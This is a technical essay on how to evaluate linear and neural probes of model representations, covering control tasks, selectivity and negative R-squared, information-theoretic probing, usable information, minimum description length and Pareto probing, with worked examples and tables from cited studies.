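In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agree that probing needs baselines but object to how control tasks combine structure and randomness. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, and a part-of-speech tagger needs the sentence to tell which. A control task gives each word a single tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging hard. No method can do better on such a task than a lookup table that returns the stored tag for known words and the most frequent tag for unknown ones.

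The control is supposed to detect a lookup table, but the objection has more force against subtracting control accuracy from real accuracy. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so control accuracy does not measure how much of the real accuracy comes from memorising. For example, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, fitted linear probes to two Pythia language models at 19 points during training. Selectivity was negative at every point for the length of a grammatical dependency and for a word's depth in the sentence's tree. Word identity is easy to read from these latents, so the random labels were easier to predict than the real ones. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models trained, so a negative value does not prove that a latent lacks the property.

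Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since people learn words largely by memory. It matters whether the language model or the probe did the memorising. A language model that stored facts about words during training has learned something about language. The control task penalises the probe for memorising pairs of words and labels from the probing dataset, which is not evidence about the frozen model.

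In Hewitt and Liang's study, the probe with a hidden layer often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They suspect that it combined a sign of plurality with a sign of a proper noun, although the model itself may not combine them. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this probe still makes fewer errors overall, so the linear probe, though more selective, is more misleading. They would use the strongest probe available, on information-theoretic grounds. Their reply is persuasive if "information" means what any readout could recover, but a stronger probe does not show what a linear readout can recover.

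*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) tries to reconcile the two sides by showing that selectivity and the measure that Pimentel and colleagues propose have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy, a loss based on the probabilities that the probe assigns, instead of accuracy. The experiments are less convincing, because the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16 in three languages when selectivity was in its original, accuracy-based form. Correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion were just as low, at 0.06 to 0.18. The choice of loss may therefore explain the disagreement, but in practice the two criteria often favour different probes.

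The strongest challenge came from an experiment in which Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022, *Probing via Prompting*) probed GPT-2 without an external classifier. They trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that led the frozen model to output part-of-speech tags. They compared this method with ordinary probes, both on the trained model and on a copy with random weights.

| Probe | Trained model, real task | Trained model, control task | Random model, real task | Random model, control task |
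|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| One-hidden-layer network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the trained model, the prompting probe has the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.80 points, which suggests that it learns the most by itself, but on the random model it learns almost nothing. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe, contrary to the assumption behind control tasks.

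Li and colleagues' result contradicts the statement in Hewitt and Liang's abstract that only the probe can learn a control task. But the layer comparison in Hewitt and Liang's paper already relies on control accuracy depending on the latents, since one linear probe has control accuracies of 75.7, 71.2 and 65.2 on three sets of them. The probe learns the random tag for each word, but it has to get the word's identity from the latent. A difference in selectivity between two models can therefore mean that word identity is easier to read from one of them, even if both encode grammar equally well. Reporting task accuracy and control accuracy separately, next to the scores on a randomly initialised model, makes this visible.

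### A recent use with a shared penalty

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted control tasks to a setting without word types. They took hidden states from chains of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer, and inserted each state into a run in which the model had to answer at once. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not, and used a linear probe to predict this label from the state.

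States from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by working out a state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built two controls around position:

- The origin control gives all states at one position the same random label. A probe can solve it only by identifying the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. A probe can then do better than chance only by learning how often each position succeeds.

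All states from one question were in the same fold, so no probe was tested on a question it had been trained on. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one. Chance is 0.5. The table shows averages over 25 tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
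| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Position therefore accounts for only a small part of what the probes can predict. However, Qwen's probe fails on a task about judging causes, where it scores 0.524, which is 0.021 below its origin control.

Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the ridge penalty λ on the real labels, from eight values between 10⁻⁴ and 10³, and reused it for the control probes of the same fold. In ridge regression, this gives the control probe exactly the same capacity as the real one, because the effective degrees of freedom depend on the latents and λ but not on the targets. In their logistic probes, the capacities match only approximately. A separate search would choose a very strong penalty for unpredictable labels, so the control would use a weaker probe than the one being tested. However, the reused penalty may suit the control task badly, in which case the control score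 understates how much a linear probe could memorise with another λ.

### Memorising and overfitting have opposite effects

Control tasks address scores that are high for the wrong reason. A strongly negative R-squared looks like the opposite problem, but the two are easy to connect because both involve a probe with many weights and a doubtful score. For example, *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026), a study of world models (networks that predict how an environment will change), reports strongly negative scores for some targets on a latent of width 768 and adopts a tuned ridge penalty in response.

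Suppose each latent depends only on which of 600 entities an input mentions, as with static word vectors, and each entity's vector has 768 independent standard normal coordinates. Each entity is also assigned a random target value with mean zero and variance 1. An unregularised linear probe fits all 600 values exactly, because it has 768 weights and there are only 600 distinct latents.

This probe has an R-squared of 1 on new mentions of the same 600 entities. With the same weights, its R-squared on entities outside the training set is about −3.59, according to the formula for the minimum-norm solution. Memorising raises the score when test items share identities with training items, and overfitting lowers it when they do not.

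The selected ridge penalty also depends on which entities the validation samples mention. If they mention known entities, the search selects the smallest penalty in the grid, because the values the probe has stored for those entities are right. With new entities, it selects the largest penalty, and the score on new entities rises towards zero. Tuning the penalty can therefore bring a negative R-squared closer to zero without stopping a probe from memorising.

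Both effects appear in Wang and colleagues' study of Pythia. Their classification tasks had the same word types in the training and test sets, so control probes could score well by memorising them. In their regression tasks, probes predicted statistics such as the log probability of a word given the previous word. For the controls, Wang and colleagues gave each distinct word or word sequence a random value, but put no sequence in both the training and test sets. The control R-squared was negative throughout training for every regression task and both models.

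Repetition made this control harder than would be expected from its sample size. The task with two-word sequences had 16,685 training samples but only about 4,100 distinct sequences, each with one independent random value.

*From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) trained neural-network probes to predict the class of an image from intermediate states of an image generator. It also permuted the labels sample by sample, so that a common identity did not cause samples to share a random label. The probes could still fit the 30,000 training labels, but their held-out accuracy was between 8 and 88 percentage points lower than with the original labels. Capacity alone did not help them on new samples. Unlike R-squared, held-out accuracy on random labels stays near chance however badly a probe overfits.

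### Why subtracting a control R-squared misleads

Selectivity is unreliable for unregularised probes because R-squared has no lower bound. A control that gives every training and test sample its own random value leaves the probe nothing to learn. For a latent of width 768 and 1,000 samples, the Gaussian formula gives this control an expected R-squared of about −3.3. Under the same conditions, a real target with a population R-squared of 0.5 scores −1.16. Subtracting the control nevertheless gives a selectivity of 2.16, more than twice the highest possible R-squared.

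The formula shows why. With more samples than coordinates, the difference is

$$R^2_{\text{real}} - R^2_{\text{control}} \approx R^2_{\text{pop}}\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

The fraction is the factor by which estimation error multiplies the noise. A probe therefore appears more selective the more it overfits. Suppose the population R-squared is 0.8 and the width is 768. With 10,000 samples, the probe is good and the difference is 0.87. With 800 samples, the difference rises to 20.6, even though the probe's own score is −4.15.

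The next table shows the same subtraction for the three models from the earlier examples, whose latents all have a population R-squared of 0.8. Each probe has 1,000 training samples. In the right half, the control reuses the λ that is best for the real target. All values come from the formulas.

| Width | Real, no penalty | Control, no penalty | Difference | Real, best λ | Control, same λ | Difference |
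|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.59 | −1.05 | 1.64 | 0.66 | −0.52 | 1.18 |
| 1,024 | −7.91 | −43.5 | 35.6 | 0.48 | −0.59 | 1.07 |
| 4,096 | 0.13 | −0.32 | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.17 | 0.32 |

Without a penalty, the model with by far the worst score has by far the highest selectivity, which is the score minus the control score. A well-chosen penalty removes this absurd value, but two of the selectivities still exceed 1. If λ is tuned separately for the control, the control score rises to about zero, so subtracting it changes almost nothing.

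Setting negative control scores to zero before subtracting them keeps selectivity from exceeding the real score. A negative control score is no evidence of useful memorising, so there is nothing to deduct.

The ratio of the two errors is more informative than the difference. For unregularised probes with more samples than coordinates, the noise factor cancels, and 1 − (1 − R²_real)/(1 − R²_control) recovers the population R-squared. This gives 0.80 for the model of width 512 but only 0.34 for the model of width 4,096, because 1,000 samples span too few directions to capture most of the signal. The cancellation also requires a linear relation and noise of equal variance for every input, so the ratio is a rough diagnostic and does not replace collecting more data.

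Wang and colleagues note that selectivity exceeds the real probe's score in all their regression tasks. This has little effect on their conclusions, because they use selectivity only to find when a property becomes easier to read during training, and the control scores hardly change over that period. When they repeated the analysis with the real scores alone, the order of events changed for only one of twelve tasks in each model.

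A control R-squared can also be negative without overfitting. Mocharla and Patel (2026) used ridge probes in *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* to predict temperature, rainfall and three other variables from the latents of satellite-image models. As a control, they randomly permuted the targets, and they tuned the penalty separately for each model. Probes on a model trained with the DINO method did far better on real targets than on permuted ones, while probes on MAE and MoCo did only slightly better. In a separate comparison with a fixed penalty of 10,000, the linear probes scored 0.50 for DINO, −0.07 for MoCo and −0.43 for MAE.

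A difference between the training and validation data is a more likely cause of the score of −0.43 than too few samples. Mocharla and Patel selected training images to be evenly spread across the globe, but did not do the same for the validation set. If the average temperature differs between the two sets, a probe that predicts little more than the training average gets a negative score, and so does its control. Too few samples could account for a score of only about −0.01, even for an unregularised probe on pure noise, because the latents have 384 coordinates and the training set had 50,000 images.

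Permuting targets image by image also cannot reveal memorisation, because the random value learned for one image does not carry over to a new one. The dataset contains images of each location on four dates. Assigning one random value to each location and holding out some dates would test whether a probe can identify locations and reproduce their values.

### A control for continuous targets

For a numerical target, a control task like Hewitt and Liang's assigns a random value to each item that recurs in the data, such as an entity, a location or an episode.

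1. Choose the unit that could let a probe recognise a test sample, such as the episode that a frame comes from.
2. Give each unit one random value, for instance by permuting the units' average targets. This preserves the spread of those averages.
3. Fit the control probe to the same latents and training samples as the real probe, with the same standardisation and the same λ.
4. Score it on new samples from the training units and, separately, on samples from new units.
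5. Repeat the procedure with at least ten random assignments and report the spread of the scores.

In step 4, a high R-squared on known units shows that the probe can identify those units and reproduce their assigned values, so a high score on the real task under the same split may arise the same way. The R-squared on new units should be zero or below, and a strongly negative value shows that the probe overfits. A clearly positive average over many assignments points to an error in the split or the code.

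Suppose a dataset has 2,000 frames from 20 episodes, and each episode has its own lighting. A linear probe needs at most 19 directions to tell the episodes apart, so under a random split of frames the control may score close to 1. A real target that hardly changes within an episode would score just as well even if the latent encoded only the lighting. Only a test on new episodes can distinguish a latent that encodes the target from one that encodes only the lighting, and 20 episodes give that test little precision.

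A control target that stays constant within each episode is a poor match for a real target that changes from frame to frame, such as an object's position. Swapping whole target sequences between episodes is better because it preserves how the target changes over time. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this, with ten permutations across three model seeds, for networks that track a changing state, such as whether the number of ones so far in a sequence is odd or even. In that task, the control probes stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real probes reached at least 99.97 per cent. In two other tasks, the control probes also did no better than a guess based on position in the sequence. That guess is the right baseline because swapped sequences still share any trend that all episodes follow. For example, if a robot always starts on the left and ends on the right, a control probe can predict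 its position fairly well from the time alone.

Some datasets contain no suitable unit for a control task. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a word-level control for part-of-speech tagging in six languages, but could not extend it to classifying news articles by topic, where the label belongs to a whole text. Names of people and places were also difficult, because one name can span several words. For these tasks they compared the trained models with untrained networks. The same comparison can be used for regression on samples that share no identities, where a control with random values can measure overfitting but gives the probe no repeated identities to memorise.

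## Measuring information and the effort of reading it out

Control tasks assume that a probe can be too powerful. Pimentel and colleagues reject this assumption. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the latent reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

T is the label and R is the latent. H(T) is the average number of bits needed to state a label, and H(T | R) is the average number still needed once the latent is known. "Information" here means what a readout of any complexity could recover about the label from the latent.

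By the data-processing inequality, applying a function to a variable cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. A latent is a function of the network's input, so it holds no more information about a label than the input does. It holds exactly as much if the network never gives two different inputs the same vector, because the input could then in principle be reconstructed from the latent. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild and conclude that BERT, a 2018 language model, contains exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence itself. By the same reasoning, any two networks that give different inputs different vectors hold the same amount of information about every label, even if one is untrained.

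Only the estimates can then differ between models. A probe's expected cross-entropy on new samples equals H(T | R) plus the error in the probe's probabilities, so H(T) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information. The most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, and restricting the probe can only loosen it, so Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 deep networks for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. A linear probe also gives a lower bound, but the gap is unknown and can differ between models. A higher bound for one model therefore does not prove that it holds more information.

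### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline. A control task replaces the labels, whereas their control function replaces the latents. It maps each of BERT's vectors to the word it stands for, and then to a vector that ignores the sentence, such as a fastText word vector. The gain is the information lost in this replacement:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T\mid c(R)) - H(T\mid R)$$

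They estimated it for part-of-speech tags in eleven languages. The table shows four of them, in bits.

| Language | Uncertainty about the tag | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The true gain cannot be negative, but the estimate was positive in only five languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to finite training sets, which left the BERT probe further from its optimum than the fastText probe. On the harder task of labelling the grammatical relation between two words, all the estimated gains were positive, but the largest was only 12 per cent of the total uncertainty.

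With perfect probes, the gain would be the information that the sentence adds to the word. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a property of the language. It would be the same for every model that keeps its inputs distinct. With real probes, a control function does not affect the ranking of two models if both use the same control vectors, because the control term cancels when one gain is subtracted from the other. The ranking then depends only on cross-entropy, and therefore on how hard the researcher searched for a good probe for each model.

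In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz find control tasks and control functions nearly equivalent because both subtract one cross-entropy from another. The error of each is the difference between the errors of two probes, plus a constant. Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the latent. Hewitt and Liang's random tags violate this assumption because each tag depends on the word, and the word can be recovered from the latent. This may be one reason the two criteria agreed weakly in Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments.

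### Why ease of extraction matters

Defenders of simple probes can accept this argument and reply that they are measuring how easily information can be read out, not how much there is. An encrypted message has high mutual information with its plain text, but nobody without the key can use it. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, point out that mutual information ignores how much computation and how many samples a readout needs. It also ranks the raw data at least as high as the best latent representation in every case.

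Pimentel and colleagues concede much of this. They write that BERT may make syntax easier to extract and that simple probes may reveal how a latent representation organises its information. They call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but do not offer one. Later that year, in *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) agreed that maximising a probe's accuracy alone teaches us about the sentence but nothing about the representation.

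The disagreement is therefore mostly about which question to ask. For comparing models with linear probes, the useful question is how much a linear readout can recover and how many samples it needs. Each measure below addresses one or both of these points.

### Usable information and its link to R-squared

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the readout explicitly. They start from a predictive family V, a set of readouts that each turn a latent into a probability distribution over the target. The family must include the option of ignoring the latent. The usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which the latent lowers the best expected loss within the family:

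$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

The first term is the lowest expected loss without the latent, and the second is the lowest with it. If V contains every possible readout, the result is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Decrypting a message increases the information usable by a reader who cannot break the code, and a network layer can increase the information usable by a linear probe.

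For a linear probe with normally distributed errors, usable information is a function of R-squared. Let V contain every normal distribution with mean wᵀh + b and a constant variance s², where w, b and s² are free.

1. The expected loss of such a readout is ½ ln(2πs²) plus its mean squared error divided by 2s².
2. For any choice of w and b, the best s² equals the mean squared error, which reduces the loss to ½ ln(2πe × mean squared error).
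3. Without the latent, the lowest mean squared error is the variance of the target, Var(Y).
4. With the latent, it is (1 − R²_pop) Var(Y), by the definition of the population R-squared.

Subtracting the second loss from the first removes Var(Y) and the constants:

$$I_{\mathcal V} = -\tfrac12\ln\left(1-R^2_{\text{pop}}\right)$$

At a population R² of 0.8, this is 0.80 nats. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Xu and colleagues give a different version, which fixes the variance at ½ and yields R² times the variance of the target. That version depends on the target's units, so measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 10,000.

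Converting R-squared to nats doesn't change how two models rank on a single target, but it changes the size of the gap between them. Halving the unexplained variance always adds 0.35 nats, whether R-squared rises from 0 to 0.5 or from 0.90 to 0.95. The conversion can therefore reverse the ranking when scores are averaged over several targets. Suppose one model has R-squared values of 0.99 and 0 on two targets, and another has 0.6 on both. The second has the higher average R-squared, 0.60 against 0.495, but the first has the higher average in nats, 1.15 against 0.46.

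Usable information for linear readouts does not depend on λ or the choice of coordinates, but an estimate of it from a ridge probe fitted to a finite sample depends on both. The next table applies the conversion to the running example, which has width 768, 1,000 samples and a population R-squared of 0.8.

| Source of R-squared | R-squared | Usable information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples, no penalty | 0.95 | 1.54 |
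| Population | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New samples, best penalty | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| New samples, no penalty | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Xu and colleagues' empirical estimate uses the same samples for fitting and scoring, like the first row, so it is nearly twice the true value here. The two rows for new samples assume that the researcher sets s² to the error on new samples. If the researcher instead sets the unregularised probe's s² from its training residuals, the probe is so overconfident that the estimate falls to about −7.3 nats. True usable information is never negative, because the family includes predictors that ignore the latent. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that its value for a single sample can be negative.

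Xu and colleagues prove that the empirical estimate of the information converges, and they give an error bound for linear readouts with weights of limited size. The bound is too loose to be of much use for wide latents. Standardised latents of width 768 have a typical length of about 28. If the targets lie within 3 units of zero, the bound with 1,000 samples and 90 per cent confidence is about 160 nats, but the information being estimated is at most half a nat for a target of variance 1.

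When researchers rank two models by usable information, the result can depend on which family of readout maps they choose. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show this for comparisons between latents. They predicted each network's latents from the other's and kept the lower of the two R-squared values. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision networks using three families of maps: rotations, rotations with rescaling, and all linear maps with a shift. Similarity rose with every enlargement of the family, so latents that differ under a restricted family can be nearly equivalent under a larger one.

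Perfect similarity under linear maps would guarantee equal population R-squared for every target, but high similarity does not. A pair can score 0.99 even if one network lacks a direction that accounts for 1 per cent of the other's variance, and a target may lie in exactly that direction. Almudévar and Ortega tested no transformers, so how well their results apply to language models is unknown.

### Description length

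Usable information describes the best readout in a family but not the effort of finding it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) accounts for that effort. In its setup, Alice has the latents and the labels, Bob has only the latents, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had the same trained probe, the message's length in bits would equal the probe's total cross-entropy. Bob has no trained probe, so Alice must also convey it, directly or indirectly.

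The online code conveys it indirectly:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed, and divide the data into blocks. Voita and Titov's first block holds 0.1 per cent of the samples, and each later block roughly doubles the total sent, so the last three end at 25, 50 and 100 per cent.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block with a uniform code, which takes log₂K bits per label for K classes.
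3. Both train the same probe on all labels sent so far.
4. Alice encodes the next block using that probe's probabilities, so a label costs few bits if the probe expected it.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

If the probe learns quickly, the later blocks are cheap. The total is closely related to the area under the probe's learning curve.

The variational code sends the probe directly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α for the weights. Alice then trains a second distribution, β, in place of a single set of weights, and minimises

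$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The first term measures how far β has moved from the prior, and gives the number of bits needed to send the probe. The second is the number of bits needed to send the labels. Weights that the data leave uncertain take few bits because Alice can send them with low precision. Voita and Titov chose a prior that also removes unneeded units.

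They tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 of ELMo consists of its context-free word vectors. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Online code, real / control | Variational code, real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
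| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags take over 60 per cent more bits with either code. The probe can memorise the random tags, but only with more samples or a larger network. After the variational method removed unneeded units, the inputs to the layer 1 probe's two hidden layers had 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

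Code length also separates layers 1 and 2, which differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy. Which layer was more accurate varied across five random seeds, but the code lengths stayed well apart. Voita and Titov also tested ten settings of probe depth and size. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings, but the code was always shorter for the real tags.

Their claim that description length is stable holds best for real labels. On layer 1, the length of the online code for the real tags ranged only from 87,000 to 96,000 bits across the settings, but for the random tags it ranged from 477,000 to 790,000 bits. A difference or ratio between the two would therefore depend heavily on the probe.

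The two codes can also rank layers differently. In a second experiment with seven tasks, the variational code was shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2 on every task, but the online code was slightly shorter for layer 2 on named entities and on relations between nouns.

This method ranks two models by the number of bits needed to send the same labels. Researchers still choose the probe family, the training procedure, the number of samples, and either the blocks or the prior. The prior is especially suspect because, as *Pareto Probing* points out, one can always "hack" it to favour certain probes.

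### An online code from ridge predictions

A ridge probe can produce an online code for a numerical target if its predictions come with a variance. Suppose the latents and targets have mean zero, the noise variance σ² is known and λ is fixed in advance. For each sample i, the researcher then does the following:

1. Fit the ridge probe to the i − 1 earlier samples and predict ŷᵢ.
2. Compute the variance of the prediction error, which includes the uncertainty in the weights:

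$$v_i = \sigma^2\left(1 + h_i^\top\left(H_{i-1}^\top H_{i-1}+\lambda I\right)^{-1}h_i\right)$$

3. Charge the sample its negative log density, ½ ln(2πvᵢ) + (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/(2vᵢ).

The code length is the sum of these terms. Because the terms use densities rather than probabilities, sending the targets would require rounding them. Rounding to the same precision adds the same constant to every model's code length.

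The sum has a closed form:

$$L = \frac n2\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac12\sum_j\ln\left(1+\frac{s_j^2}{\lambda}\right) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\min_w\left[\sum_i\left(y_i-w^\top h_i\right)^2+\lambda\sum_j w_j^2\right]$$

The last bracket is the ridge objective, and the sⱼ are the singular values of the training latents. The middle term adds to the code length for every direction in which the latents vary appreciably compared with λ. For this probe, the variational code has exactly the same length if α is the normal prior that corresponds to λ and β is the exact posterior.

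The table gives expected values for width 768, a population R-squared of 0.8 and the best penalty, λ = 192. The baseline is a code that uses only the mean and variance of the target.

| Samples | Saving if Bob knew the best weights (nats) | Cost of learning the weights (nats) | Net saving (nats) | Net saving per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 805 | 588 | 217 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 8,047 | 1,510 | 6,537 | 0.65 |

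As the number of samples grows, the saving per sample approaches the usable information of 0.80 nats, because the effort of learning the readout is spread over more samples. The code length for a finite sample therefore depends on both how much a linear readout could recover and how hard that readout is to find.

The penalty is essential here because a sequential probe is fitted at every smaller sample size. If the dataset has more samples than coordinates, these sizes include the interpolation peak, where the two numbers are about equal. Fitting in blocks avoids the peak only if no block happens to end near it. With 6,400 samples and Voita and Titov's schedule, one block ends at 12.5 per cent, or 800 samples. An unregularised probe of width 768 fitted to those samples would predict the next 800 targets with an expected R-squared of −4.15, compared with 0.50 for the best ridge probe.

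In practice σ² and the best λ are unknown, so Alice and Bob must either estimate them from the earlier samples or send them, which adds to the code length. The order of the samples also affects the length, so it makes sense to average over several random orders. For data from episodes, each block should consist of whole episodes, as in grouped cross-validation, or the code will be too short.

### Loss as a function of sample size

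Whitney and colleagues show these measures on one graph of the probe's expected loss on new data against the number of training samples, n. A validation score is the height of the curve at a single n. Mutual information corresponds to the height with unlimited samples and a sufficiently flexible probe, and description length is the area under the curve up to n. Validation score and description length both depend on n, so either can rank two models differently as the dataset grows.

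In a constructed example, the label is the parity of a hidden subset of an input's bits, that is, whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the raw input. The noisy copy is useful from the first sample but never improves, while the raw input is useless until there are enough samples to solve for the subset, after which it gives perfect predictions.

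The same happens with ELMo's layers on part-of-speech tagging. Losses and code lengths are in nats.

| Samples | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Code length | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | Loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Code length | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 has the shortest code with 461 samples but by far the longest with the full dataset. The stability that Voita and Titov reported across probe settings therefore does not extend to dataset size.

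Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss, the tolerance ε, instead of the sample size. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of samples with which the probe's expected loss falls to ε, and the surplus description length is the area between the probe's loss curve and ε. At a tolerance of 0.1, layer 1 needed 237,967 samples and layer 2 needed all 474,838. Layer 0 did not reach the tolerance, so its result is a lower bound instead of a ranking. The two finite values differ by almost a factor of two, which suggests that the sample sizes tested were widely spaced.

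For a ridge probe, the tolerance can be a value of R-squared. At width 768 and a population R-squared of 0.8, the best ridge probe needs about 1,150 samples to reach 0.6, and this number grows in proportion to the width. The method assumes that more data never raises the loss, which is false for an unregularised probe near the interpolation peak. At the same width, such a probe exceeds an R-squared of 0.15 with 400 samples, falls below it by 600 and exceeds it again only at just over 1,000, so the number of samples needed to reach 0.15 is ambiguous.

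Researchers still choose the tolerance ε and the probing algorithm. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs. This is risky for linear probes because a large nonlinear model may reach a loss that no linear readout of either latent can match. Both models would then need infinitely many samples to reach ε.

### Accuracy against complexity

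In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues measure accuracy and complexity separately instead of adding them into one code length. They show that preferring simple probes above all leads to an absurd result, just as preferring accurate ones does. If only very simple probes count, the best representation for part-of-speech tagging is a one-hot encoding, which gives every word its own coordinate and holds no information about the sentence. This is because a word's identity is usually enough to predict its tag, and no representation makes that identity easier to read.

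Pimentel and colleagues instead propose fitting many probes of different complexity to each representation and keeping the ones that no other probe beats on both accuracy and complexity. These probes form the Pareto frontier. Researchers can then compare two models along the whole frontier or by the area under it, which Pimentel and colleagues call the Pareto hypervolume. They advise against reporting the area without the frontier itself.

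Pimentel and colleagues measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For neural-network probes, they shuffled the training labels token by token and recorded how accurately the probe could fit them. Under the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors outperformed BERT at every level of complexity for part-of-speech tags in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. They attribute this to the task, because looking up each word's usual tag was already 72 to 87 per cent accurate in the five languages they studied.

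They therefore switched to full dependency parsing, in which the probe must recover a sentence's grammatical tree. BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText. BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27. The harder task mostly restored the expected ranking, which is reassuring, but choosing a task because it produces that ranking would be circular.

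For a numerical target, there are fewer complexity measures to choose from, because the probe has only one row of weights. Its rank is 1, and its nuclear norm is the length of the weight vector. Ridge penalises the square of this length, so a search over λ already produces a curve of R-squared against complexity. But if one model's activations are ten times as large as another's, its probe needs a weight vector only a tenth as long to make the same predictions, and so looks simpler. Using effective degrees of freedom removes this dependence on overall scale, but not the dependence on the relative scale of different directions.

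Shuffled targets have a different drawback, which is that they make a wider latent's unregularised probe count as more complex whatever the real targets are. For least squares with p coordinates and n > p samples, the expected training R-squared on shuffled targets is about p/n, so with 1,000 samples it is 0.51 at width 512 and 0.77 at width 768.

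## What a tuned penalty leaves unequal between models

Tuning the ridge penalty adapts each model's probe to the width and noise of its latents, but a wider latent still needs more samples. A comparison between tuned probes can still favour the narrower model when samples are few, and can favour the wider one when there are many, even if training put nothing useful in the extra coordinates.

### Two widths and one target

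Suppose two models have latents of width 192 and 768, and both have a population R-squared of 0.8. Within each latent, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The scores in this example are calculated from the earlier formulas for least squares and ridge, not measured.

| 1,000 training samples | Width 192 | Width 768 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Best penalty | 0.76 | 0.56 |

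The penalty removes about two-thirds of the gap. The rest remains because the wider model's probe has to learn 768 weights from the same amount of data that the narrower model's probe uses to learn 192. In this setting the best ridge score depends only on the ratio of samples to width, so the wider model needs 4,000 samples to reach a score of 0.76, which the narrower one reaches with 1,000.

Now suppose that the wider latent is better, with a population R-squared of 0.85.

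| Training samples | Width 192, no penalty | Width 768, no penalty | Width 192, best penalty | Width 768, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 2,000 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 3,000 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 5,000 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

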